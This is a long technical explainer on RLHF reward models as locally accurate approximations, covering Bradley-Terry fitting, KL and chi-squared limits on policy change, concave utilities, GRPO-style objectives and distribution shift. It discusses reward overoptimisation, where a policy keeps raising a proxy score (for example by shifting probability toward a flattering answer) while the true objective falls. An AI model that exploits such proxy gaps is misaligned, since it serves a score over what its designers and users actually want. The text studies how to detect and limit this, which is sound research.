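# Reward models as local approximations, and how far a policy may be optimised against them

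## What does it mean for a learned reward to be accurate only locally?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each output a numerical score. The system then trains to earn high scores. The reward model stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers want but cannot score directly at scale.

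A learned reward tends to be reliable for outputs like those in its training data and less reliable for others, and training a system against it changes the system's outputs. Similarly, a tangent line matches a curve closely near the point where they touch, but less closely further away. If training goes on too long, the score may keep rising while the true objective falls, which is called overoptimisation. How well the tangent comparison fits depends on why the reward is accurate only locally, and researchers have found more than one reason.

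### From preferences to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is usually a whole answer y, so the policy π(y | x) is a probability distribution over answers. The model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training "moves" the policy, meaning that it shifts probability from some answers to others.

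*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025; latest version November 2026), divides the basic recipe into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers, which produces the supervised model. They then collect human comparisons of answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the policy, which starts as a copy of the supervised model, answers new prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Recipes have since grown to many rounds and now include other signals, such as automatic checks of mathematical answers.

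The method uses comparisons because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The record shows that the annotator preferred the second reply but includes no score for either, so inferring scores from such records requires an assumption about how scores lead to choices.

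The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) turns this into σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds; a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points 95%. Training looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all comparisons of

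loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The loss includes only answers that somebody compared. In the standard recipe, those answers come from the supervised model, and a neural network extrapolates the score of any other answer.

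Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy with a high expected reward, which for a single prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y),

with the sum running over all possible answers. The expression is linear in the policy's probabilities: if an answer becomes twice as likely, its contribution doubles.

### A curve and its tangent

A first-order approximation, or linearization, estimates a function from its value and slope at one point. For a function f near a point a,

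f(x) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)(x − a).

At x = 1, the curve f(x) = 4x − x² has value 3 and slope 2, so its tangent line there is 3 + 2(x − 1). At x = 1.1 the curve is at 3.19 and the line is at 3.20, a negligible difference. At x = 2 the curve peaks at 4, while the line is at 5. At x = 3 the curve is back at 3, and the line is at 7.

The gap between the line and the curve is (x − 1)², so a step ten times as long brings an error a hundred times as large. An optimiser with access only to the line would make a good first move, because the slope at x = 1 is correct, but it would keep increasing x for ever because the line has no peak. The safe distance depends on how sharply the curve bends, which can't be determined from the value and slope at a single point.

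### Measuring how far a policy has moved

For a policy, the counterpart of x − a is the difference between the new policy's probability distribution over answers, P, and the old policy's, Q. There are several ways to measure this difference, and three recur in the research on overoptimisation.

- Total variation is ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
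- KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), the average log-ratio of new to old probabilities under the new policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.
- Chi-squared divergence is Σ Q(y) (P(y)/Q(y) − 1)², the variance under the old policy of the ratio of new to old probabilities.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a frank one and a flattering one. The old policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after some training the new policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios of new to old are 2/3 and 4. Then

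total variation = ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3

KL divergence = 0.6 log(2/3) + 0.4 log 4 = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats

chi-squared = 0.9 × (−1/3)² + 0.1 × 3² = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0.

Now let the flattering answer start from 1% instead of 10% and gain the same 30 points.

| Flattering answer | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 10% to 40% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| from 1% to 31% | 0.30 | 0.82 | 9.1 |

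Total variation is the same in both cases, but KL more than doubles and chi-squared rises ninefold. The difference between the cases matters for a reward model because annotators saw few of the answers that the old policy rarely gave.

Pinsker's inequality bounds the square of total variation by half the KL divergence, and *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) lists another inequality that bounds KL by log(1 + chi-squared). Bounding chi-squared therefore bounds KL, which in turn bounds total variation. The reverse does not hold, since two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an enormous KL divergence. Sason and Verdú omit the factor of one half in total variation, so their value for the first pair would be 0.6. KL also depends on the order of its arguments, so swapping old and new in that pair gives 0.23 nats instead of 0.31.

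For small moves, KL and chi-squared are nearly proportional. If the probability of the flattering answer rises from 10% to 11%, KL is 0.00054 and chi-squared is 0.0011, almost exactly twice as much. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states more generally that most divergences of this family behave like chi-squared when the distributions are close. KL and chi-squared both grow with the square of a small move, as the tangent's error does, so they are natural quantities to limit when the worry is the error of a linear approximation.

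### Why a training signal may hold only near the current policy

A reward may be accurate only locally because designers care about the output distribution as a whole, while expected reward averages the scores of single answers. They may want varied behaviour, or behaviour that matches an expert's overall pattern. In tasks with many steps, the distribution is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study goals of both kinds and observe that, in general, no fixed reward can express a nonlinear goal. For example, whether one more limerick adds variety depends on how many limericks the policy already writes. An algorithm can instead use the slope of the goal at the current policy as the reward, provided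 that it recalculates the slope as the policy changes. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as a problem that is linear only locally, which is why each update has to stay close to the last policy.

The training data also limits where a reward model is accurate. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is trained on the supervised model's answers but then has to score a policy whose answers resemble those less and less. Even with unlimited comparisons of the supervised model's answers, a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will learn the best approximation for those answers, which is generally not the best approximation for a later policy's answers.

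The remaining reason would apply even if the goal were a simple average and the reward were perfect. In a task with several steps, early actions determine which situations come up later. For a language model, the situation at each step is the prompt plus the tokens so far, so changing the first sentence changes the context for every later token. Algorithms estimate the benefit of an update from samples generated by a recent version of the policy, called the rollout policy, so the estimate weights each situation by how often the rollout policy reached it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this estimate as a first-order approximation of the true improvement, because the two have the same value and gradient at the current policy. One of the paper's bounds on the error contains the factor T(T − 1) for an answer of up to T tokens,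 which is zero for a single step, where the estimate is exact.

The linearised goal and the old-state estimate are Taylor expansions in the strict sense. Each approximates a specific function and matches it to first order at the current policy. If the function is smooth, the error shrinks with the square of the step size.

A reward model is trained to minimise an average loss over a set of comparisons. Unlike a Taylor expansion, which matches a function's value and slope at a chosen point, it need not match the true objective in either respect, even at the policy that supplied the data. Annotators also make mistakes, and a finite sample leaves gaps. Moving far from that policy is not harmful in itself. If the true objective is an average over answers, a reward model that scored every answer correctly would be right for every policy, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities.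 The harm depends on which answers gain probability. A policy could move a long way among answers that the data cover well and lose nothing, or get worse by shifting a little probability onto one badly overrated answer. A tangent is often a useful analogy for a reward model, but a formula for the tangent's error does not automatically apply to the reward model.

The distinction also affects how hard the error is to fix. After a policy has changed, a program can recompute the gradient of a known objective or draw new samples without human input. An outdated reward model may need human judgements about answers that no annotator has seen. An ordinary RLHF run on a chatbot can have both an outdated reward model and an estimate based on an earlier policy, and a limit on policy change that is tight enough for one may be too loose for the other.

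Researchers have four main ways to keep optimisation where the reward still tracks the goal. A trust region confines each update to policies close to the current one, where the approximation is good enough to rely on. A KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Lambert finds this penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. A Frank-Wolfe update finds the best policy for the current linearised reward and mixes only a small share of it into the existing policy. A refresh retrains or corrects the reward model so that it scores the current policy's outputs accurately.

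## When is a reward exactly the first-order approximation of a goal?

The tangent comparison is exact when designers can write the goal as a smooth function of the policy's occupancy measure and the reward is the slope of that function. For such goals, we can calculate how a reward that is correct for one policy becomes wrong for the next.

### The slope of a goal is a reward

Let μ be a policy's occupancy measure, so that μ(s, a) is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, μ is simply the distribution over answers. A utility F gives each possible μ a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning the number is the expected reward,

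F(μ) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a),

with the sum running over all states and actions. This is linear in μ. As Geist, Pérolat and colleagues point out in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it is not linear in the policy. If an agent has to open a door and then pick up a coin, and does each with probability p, it gets the coin with probability p², so doubling p quadruples the expected reward. In terms of occupancy that curvature disappears, because the expected reward is proportional to how often the agent picks up the coin. Any curvature that remains in F comes from the goal itself.

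For a curved goal, write r_μ(s, a) = ∂F/∂μ(s, a) for the slope of F at the current occupancy measure. It is the rate at which utility rises as the policy takes action a in state s a little more often. The first-order estimate of the utility of another occupancy measure ν is

F(ν) ≈ F(μ) + Σ (ν(s, a) − μ(s, a)) r_μ(s, a).

The only part of the estimate that depends on ν is Σ ν(s, a) r_μ(s, a), which is an expected reward, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the estimate with r_μ as its reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) call r_μ the "shadow reward" in *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic*, and use the chain rule to show that the gradient of F with respect to the policy's parameters equals the ordinary policy gradient for that reward. A small enough step that raises the expected shadow reward also raises F.

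*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) lists goals that researchers have written as utilities. Differentiating four of these utilities gives the following rewards.

| Goal | Utility F(μ) | Reward at the current μ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Σ μ r | r |
| Matching an expert's occupancy μ_E | −Σ (μ − μ_E)² | 2(μ_E − μ) |
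| Exploring widely | −Σ μ log μ | −log μ − 1 |
| Earning reward while staying near earlier data | Σ μ r − λ KL(μ, μ_data) | r − λ log(μ/μ_data) − λ |

When F is linear, as in the first row, the reward does not depend on μ, so one fixed reward suffices and the first-order estimate is exact at any distance. In the other rows, the reward for an action falls as the policy takes it more often. These utilities are concave, meaning they bend downwards as 4x − x² does, and so never rise above their tangents. The first-order estimate can therefore be too high but never too low.

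Lin and colleagues use a constant L to measure how much the goal bends. When the occupancy measure μ changes, each entry of the reward changes by at most L times the sum of the absolute changes in μ. L is 0 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 2 for matching an expert. For exploration it is 1/τ, where τ is a small constant that they add to the probabilities to keep the slope finite at zero. By standard calculus, the estimate's error in a one-step task is at most 2L times the square of the total variation between μ and ν. If a policy shifts a tenth of its probability while learning to match an expert, the error is at most 0.04.

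Economists developed the same construction decades earlier. Expected utility theory assumes that people rank gambles by a probability-weighted average of utilities, which is linear in the probabilities. Experiments showed that people systematically violate the independence axiom behind this assumption. *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina, 1982) showed that the theory's basic tools survive without the axiom, as long as preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities. *Local utility functions* (Bardsley, 1993) explains that the average of a "local utility function" approximates the person's true ranking for small changes in risk, but large changes alter the local utility function itself.

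### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers with qualities q = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), and that the designers want variety as well as quality. They choose the utility

F(p) = q·p − ½‖p‖²,

where p lists the probabilities of the three answers. The first term is the average quality. The squared length ‖p‖² = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² is the chance that two independent samples turn out to be the same answer, so the second term takes off half a point times the chance of a repeat.

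The policy starts out uniform. Its average quality is 0.667 and its chance of a repeat is 0.333, so F = 0.667 − 0.167 = 0.5. The slope of F is q − p, which makes the current reward (0.667, 0.467, −0.133). Answer 1 has the highest reward, and the policy that maximises expected reward gives answer 1 every time. Getting there changes the probabilities by (+0.667, −0.333, −0.333), for an estimated gain of

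0.667 × 0.667 − 0.333 × 0.467 + 0.333 × 0.133 = 0.333.

The true gain is zero. Average quality rises to 1, but any two samples now match, so F = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as before.

A policy that moves a fraction γ of the way to answer 1 has an estimated utility of 0.5 + γ/3 and a true utility of 0.5 + γ/3 − γ²/3.

| Share of the way to answer 1 | Estimated F | True F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
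| 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.563 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.563 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.500 |

The best point on this path is halfway along it. The probabilities there are (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) and the reward has become (0.333, 0.633, 0.033), so answer 2 now has a higher reward than answer 1. An algorithm that kept the old reward would keep moving towards answer 1 and lose the entire gain.

The best policy overall is (0.6, 0.4, 0), with F = 0.92 − 0.26 = 0.66. The reward there is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Answers 1 and 2 have equal rewards, so moving a little probability between them does not change F to first order, and giving any probability to answer 3 would lower F.

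Geist and colleagues interpret this condition as an equilibrium. Suppose each person in a large crowd picks an answer and earns the reward that goes with the crowd's current mix. In a uniform crowd, a person who switched to answer 1 would earn 0.333 more than the average, which matches the estimated gain calculated above. In a crowd split 60 to 40 between answers 1 and 2, nobody can gain by switching, so that split is an equilibrium. Geist and colleagues prove that, for a concave F, the equilibria of this game are exactly the policies that maximise F. Because a concave function lies below its tangent, the largest estimated gain, though overoptimistic, gives a useful upper limit on the improvement still available. At the uniform start, the limit is 0.333 and the improvement available is 0.16.

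### Why no fixed reward has the same optimum

No fixed reward can have the same set of best policies as F. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so some policy that always gives the same answer maximises it, whereas the only maximiser of F is the mixture (0.6, 0.4, 0). For example, this mixture maximises the reward (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), but so does a policy that always gives answer 1, for which F is only 0.5, and one that always gives answer 2, for which F is 0.3.

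This is an instance of a lemma that Çelikok and colleagues take from *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021). For some decision problem and some concave utility, no stationary reward (one that depends only on the state and the action) has the same maximisers as the utility. The proof is similar to the three-answer case. Any stationary reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but no deterministic policy maximises a utility such as entropy, which is highest when behaviour is spread out.

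The lemma does not rule out a reward that changes during training. Zahavy and colleagues show that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve these problems if it receives a suitable new reward in each round. The average of the resulting policies then converges to the optimum. Frank-Wolfe updates are one way to do this.

Çelikok and colleagues use the lemma to warn against the standard method of inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. In their example, a ship's captain values port A at 10, port B at 5, port C at 1 and entering dangerous waters at −100. The captain is prone to mistakes under mental strain, and so takes a route to port B that leaves more room for error. The standard method assumes that the captain's behaviour maximises expected reward, so it rules out the captain's true values, however many voyages the data contain.

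A fixed reward can reproduce the utility of every policy only when F is linear. But for some nonlinear utilities, including the most common ones in language-model training, a fixed reward can still have the same best policies. For example, if expected reward is positive, its square is a nonlinear utility, but the same policies maximise both.

### Curved functions of the success rate

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward on a prompt is then the policy's success rate p. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms perform gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over prompts, where h is an increasing function that differs between algorithms. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, has h(p) =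 p. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model only on its own correct answers, has an h close to log p. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Its h is close to 2 arcsin √p.

The slope of h is the reward for a correct answer, if a wrong answer earns zero.

| Success rate | h(p) = p | h(p) = log p | h(p) = 2 arcsin √p |
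|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that GRPO's standardised reward is exactly this slope multiplied by (r − p) if the true mean and standard deviation replace the group's estimates. A correct answer therefore receives +3 on a prompt with a 10% success rate, +1 at 50% and +0.33 at 90%, although the checker's mark is the same each time. GRPO calculates these values from new samples, so the reward is updated as the policy changes. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) limits the equivalence to fully online training. GRPO as first published can make several passes over one batch of samples, and it then maximises a different objective that averages over the old policy's answers.

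Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p. On a single prompt, every increasing h is maximised by the same policies, those that always answer correctly, and so is the fixed 0-or-1 reward. The same holds across many prompts if the policy is flexible enough to solve them all.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a case for the logarithm, based on the expansion

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

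Keeping only the first term leaves p − 1, which is expected reward minus a constant. In this sense, reinforcement learning on correct answers is a first-order approximation of maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised learning. The approximation is always taken at p = 1, whatever the current policy's value of p, so keeping updates small doesn't reduce its error. It is good for a prompt the model nearly always solves (log 0.9 is −0.105, against an estimate of −0.1) and poor for one it rarely solves (log 0.1 is −2.30, against −0.9).

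The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* divides the summed gradient by the number of correct samples, whereas REINFORCE divides by the number of all samples. With this change, each additional sample adds one more term of the series. On mathematical reasoning tasks, the resulting models used test-time samples up to 20 times as efficiently as models trained with GRPO. This result is compatible with Davis and Recht's argument, because their equivalence applies to policies that can solve every prompt. A real model has limited capacity and training time, so there is a trade-off between progress on some prompts and progress on others, and h determines the rate of that trade-off.

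### Scoring answers as a set

In the three-answer example, F(p) is the expected score of two sampled answers, where the score is their average quality minus a half-point penalty if they are the same. More generally, designers can choose a function f that scores a set of n sampled answers and train the policy to raise its expected value. The probability of drawing a set has a factor of p for each answer, so the expected score is usually nonlinear in the policy.

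Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, derive a reward for single answers from such a score. They define the marginal set advantage of an answer y as

A(y) = E[f(y, y₂, …, yₙ)] − E[f(y₁, …, yₙ)],

where the policy supplies all the answers other than y. It is the average score of sets that contain y, less the average score of all sets. Apart from a factor of n and a constant, it is also the slope of the expected score with respect to the probability of y. For the uniform policy in the three-answer example, the marginal advantages are 0.167, 0.067 and −0.233. Subtracting the mean from the earlier reward (0.667, 0.467, −0.133) and halving the result gives the same numbers.

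In practice, the algorithm samples N answers to a prompt, forms subsets of size n, scores each subset, and gives every answer the average advantage of the subsets that include it. GRPO or another standard algorithm can then use these values in place of its own advantages. Orney and colleagues stress that the marginal advantage does not make the task ordinary reinforcement learning, because an answer's value depends on what else the policy tends to produce.

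Pass@n, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct, shows how large the dependence can be. If the success rate is p, a correct answer has a marginal advantage of (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight samples, the advantage of the same answer falls about a hundredfold, from 0.43 at a 10% success rate to 0.004 at 50%. Pass@n still has a fixed-reward equivalent, because always giving a correct answer remains optimal. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that best-of-n objectives with a single reward function cannot guarantee variety.

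They get variety from uncertainty about the reward. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want a formal letter, the other half want a casual one, and each user receives two drafts. If the policy writes a formal draft with probability p, the chance that a user gets at least one suitable draft is ½ + p(1 − p). That is 50% if every draft is formal and 75% if the two styles are equally likely. The even mixture is the only optimum, so the lemma applies and no fixed reward is equivalent. GX-Chen and colleagues prove the general version for m equally likely reward functions that each give 1 to a different answer and 0 to all others. With any number of samples from two upwards, the best policy gives each of the m answers probability 1/m.

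Poly-EPO itself uses a different set score: the fraction of correct answers times the number of distinct reasoning strategies, divided by the set size n. A language model sorts the answers into strategies. Under this score, a wrong answer can earn a positive advantage if its strategy differs from the others. Suppose that 90% of samples use a method that works and 10% use one that fails. With sets of three, the average score is 0.40 for sets that contain a given failed attempt and 0.36 for all sets, so training makes the failing method more common. If the split is 80% to 20%, a failed attempt has a slightly negative advantage.

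In this small case, the score is highest when the policy is wrong about 18% of the time. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' objection that diversity bonuses in general can rank a varied policy with lower reward above a better one. The objection is weaker when a problem can be solved in several ways, because a policy can then be both varied and correct.

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on 53,000 mathematics problems and compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with GRPO plus a diversity bonus for single answers. On held-out problems, Poly-EPO raised the share solved within k attempts by up to 20%. The untrained base model overtook both GRPO variants once it had 32 attempts, a sign that they had lost variety. During training, the number of distinct successful strategies rose with Poly-EPO, stayed roughly flat with the bonus, and fell with plain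 GRPO after about 200 steps. These counts are weaker evidence than the share of problems solved, because the same model counted the strategies and supplied Poly-EPO's diversity score.

*SetPO* (2026) starts with an ordinary advantage for each answer and adds the answer's contribution to the diversity of its group, multiplied by an adjustable weight. *SPIRAL* (2026) keeps the marginal set advantage but uses an objective that doesn't require a measure of diversity.

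### Feedback from people who watch the learner

A reward can also depend on the policy because a human trainer supplies it while watching the policy improve. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants gave feedback from −50 to +50 after each step. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, which for two rounds was bad (straight through the green), alright (a needlessly long detour) or good (the shortest permitted route). In the third round, every dog took the detour.

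People gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good. They praised the same action in the same place when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticised it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles an advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V is the expected future reward from following the current policy throughout. On this account, praise for a good action should fade as the learner adopts it, because V rises to meet Q. A mediocre action should earn praise from a poor learner and criticism from a good one. Their algorithm, COACH, uses the trainer's feedback directly as the advantage in a policy-gradient update. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop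 Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant converges if the feedback really is the current advantage.

Feedback of this kind becomes outdated even when the goal is linear. Without the variety term, only the qualities (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) count in the three-answer example. Under the uniform policy, the average quality is 0.667 and answer 2 has an advantage of +0.133. Once the policy gives answer 1 almost every time, answer 2 has an advantage of −0.2 and answer 1 has an advantage of about 0. Someone who compared answer 2's early advantage with answer 1's late advantage would wrongly conclude that answer 2 is better.

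A similar failure occurred on a physical robot. TAMER, an earlier algorithm, treats feedback as samples of a fixed reward function. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a robot, first to stay still in front of a ball, using many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward on seeing a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once more, and it drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier burst and so lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours in the study, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones.

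The robot results are qualitative, and the trainer was a co-author who knew which strategies suited COACH. The dog experiment is better evidence that feedback depends on the learner, but it covers one simple task, and the researchers told participants beforehand how good their dog was. Its results also fit the advantage formula only partly. A dog that had always taken the detour should have received feedback near zero for taking it again, but its average was −18.3, the harshest of the three. People may have been comparing the dog with the target behaviour as well as with its own past. The exact form of the feedback matters because *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, reports from tests with synthetic feedback that convergence depends critically on whether the feedback is the type the algorithm assumes.

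Chatbot training mostly avoids this problem, because a shift in the baseline cancels out when people compare two answers to the same prompt, but a change in the ranking does not cancel out. An annotator who valued variety as F does would prefer more of answer 1 to more of answer 2 at the uniform start, but would prefer more of answer 2 after the policy had moved halfway. A reward model trained on the early choices would then favour the wrong answer.

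## Why does a reward model fitted to one policy fail on another?

A reward model can fail on a later policy even if people's rankings of answers never change. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model too simple to represent those rankings exactly can only approximate them, and that the approximation it learns depends on the answers in its training data.

### The best fit moves with the data

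Suppose that x measures how much detail an answer gives, and that the true reward is 4x − x², the curve used earlier to illustrate tangents. The reward peaks at x = 2 because readers want neither too little detail nor too much. Suppose the reward model can represent only straight lines. If the training answers are spread symmetrically around x = m, the least-squares line has a slope of 4 − 2m, which is 2 when m = 1 and −2 when m = 3.

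A policy that starts at x = 1 and trains against the first line will keep adding detail past x = 2, even though the true reward falls from there. More comparisons of the original answers would not help, because they would only make the estimated slope of 2 more precise.

The best-fitting line here has the same slope as the tangent at the centre of the data and differs from it only by a constant, which doesn't affect comparisons. The match is rarely this close. If the answers were spread unevenly, for example, the two slopes would differ. Reward models also learn from comparisons instead of scores, but the slope is almost the same if the answers are close together.

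Ackermann and colleagues make the argument for any reward model. Let L_π(θ) be the expected comparison loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from policy π. Let θ° minimise this loss for the supervised model and θ* minimise it for the current policy π. By definition,

L_π(θ°) ≥ L_π(θ*).

As the number of comparisons grows, standard training converges to θ°, but the policy updates require θ*. The policy gradient is then generally wrong too, so RLHF may not find the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. The inequality does not show how large the gap is or how quickly it grows. θ* is itself only the best available fit for the answers the policy currently gives, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that using it would not guarantee an optimal policy.

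A task with one situation and two-dimensional actions, each a point in a square, illustrates the problem. The true reward is the action's distance from a circle of radius 0.7, plus a wave in each direction, so it has many peaks and troughs. The initial policy picks points from a normal distribution around the centre. The reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units, too few to reproduce the whole reward surface.

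In an experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, the reward model at first ranked pairs of the policy's actions accurately. Its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined. They then refitted the reward model after every 200,000 samples, using importance weighting to emphasise old comparisons of actions that the current policy was likely to take. Within three rounds the policy was close to optimal, while standard training stagnated.

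The refits used no new comparisons, which suggests that the original data already contained useful information about the later policy's actions but the small network could not fit all of it at once. The evidence comes from only one task, which was designed to make the reward model too simple. The method also measures the KL penalty from a newer policy after each refit, which may explain part of the gain.

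### When the reward model can represent the truth

If the reward model in the example about detail has a squared term, its best fit is 4x − x² itself, wherever the answers are centred. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove a general version for kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that includes both straight-line fits and very flexible ones. As data accumulate, the fitted function converges to the closest approximation to the true function that the model can represent. That approximation depends on the training distribution, unless the model can represent the true function itself.

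Researchers disagree about whether reward models can represent human preferences. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that modern models have enough parameters to come close to representing the true function. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences generally lie outside what a reward model can represent. Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that even a very rich class of smooth functions excludes functions with sudden jumps, so size alone doesn't settle the question. Human judgements can have such jumps, since one wrong digit can make a good answer useless. Even a flexible enough reward model could fail if the Bradley-Terry model, which links scores to choices, does not describe how people choose.

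Even if the truth is available, a finite set of comparisons determines some parts of it poorly. Ge and colleagues prove that, in this case, ordinary maximum likelihood on the old data is the best possible method for the new distribution, up to a constant factor. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its excess loss on the new distribution is at most proportional to

Tr(I_new I_old⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of training examples. The matrices I_new and I_old are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely data from each distribution would determine each parameter.

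For example, suppose a reward depends on accuracy and flattery. If 99% of the information in the old comparisons concerns accuracy and 1% concerns flattery, whereas the new policy's answers vary equally in both, the trace is 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01 = 50.5, compared with 2 if the distribution had not changed. The reward model would need about 25 times as many comparisons to keep its error the same. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a similar amplification of the training error in terms of chi-squared divergence.

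Optimisation makes these gaps more dangerous because it raises the probability of the highest-scoring answers, including any that score highly by chance. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study rewards that are linear in known features, with a reward model that can represent the true reward. They prove that the estimated parameters converge in the directions that the data cover. But they also construct a problem with four answers in which always choosing the top-scoring one earns, on average, at least 0.1 less reward than the best choice, however many comparisons the data contain.

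A single rarely seen answer can make a reward model fail on a new policy. If an answer appears in only one comparison and wins by luck, maximum likelihood gives it as large a lead over its rival as the model allows. Thousands of comparisons between other answers do not correct that lead. To address this, Zhu and colleagues rank policies by a pessimistic estimate, which subtracts a larger margin from answers that the data cover poorly. In their four-answer problem, the chosen policy's shortfall in reward then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They see this as a theoretical reason for keeping a policy close to the one that supplied the data.

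Measurements on a language model are consistent with either explanation, that the reward model is too simple or that it was fitted to too little data. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. At intervals they sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference in their reward scores. The differences shrank as training went on, until most pairs had nearly equal scores. Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to tell answers apart. But reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more alike, so the true differences in quality may have shrunk too. Human rankings of the later pairs would help separate the two effects.

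### Proxies that leave something out

A reward can also fail because it omits something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, all of which a person values. The person gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

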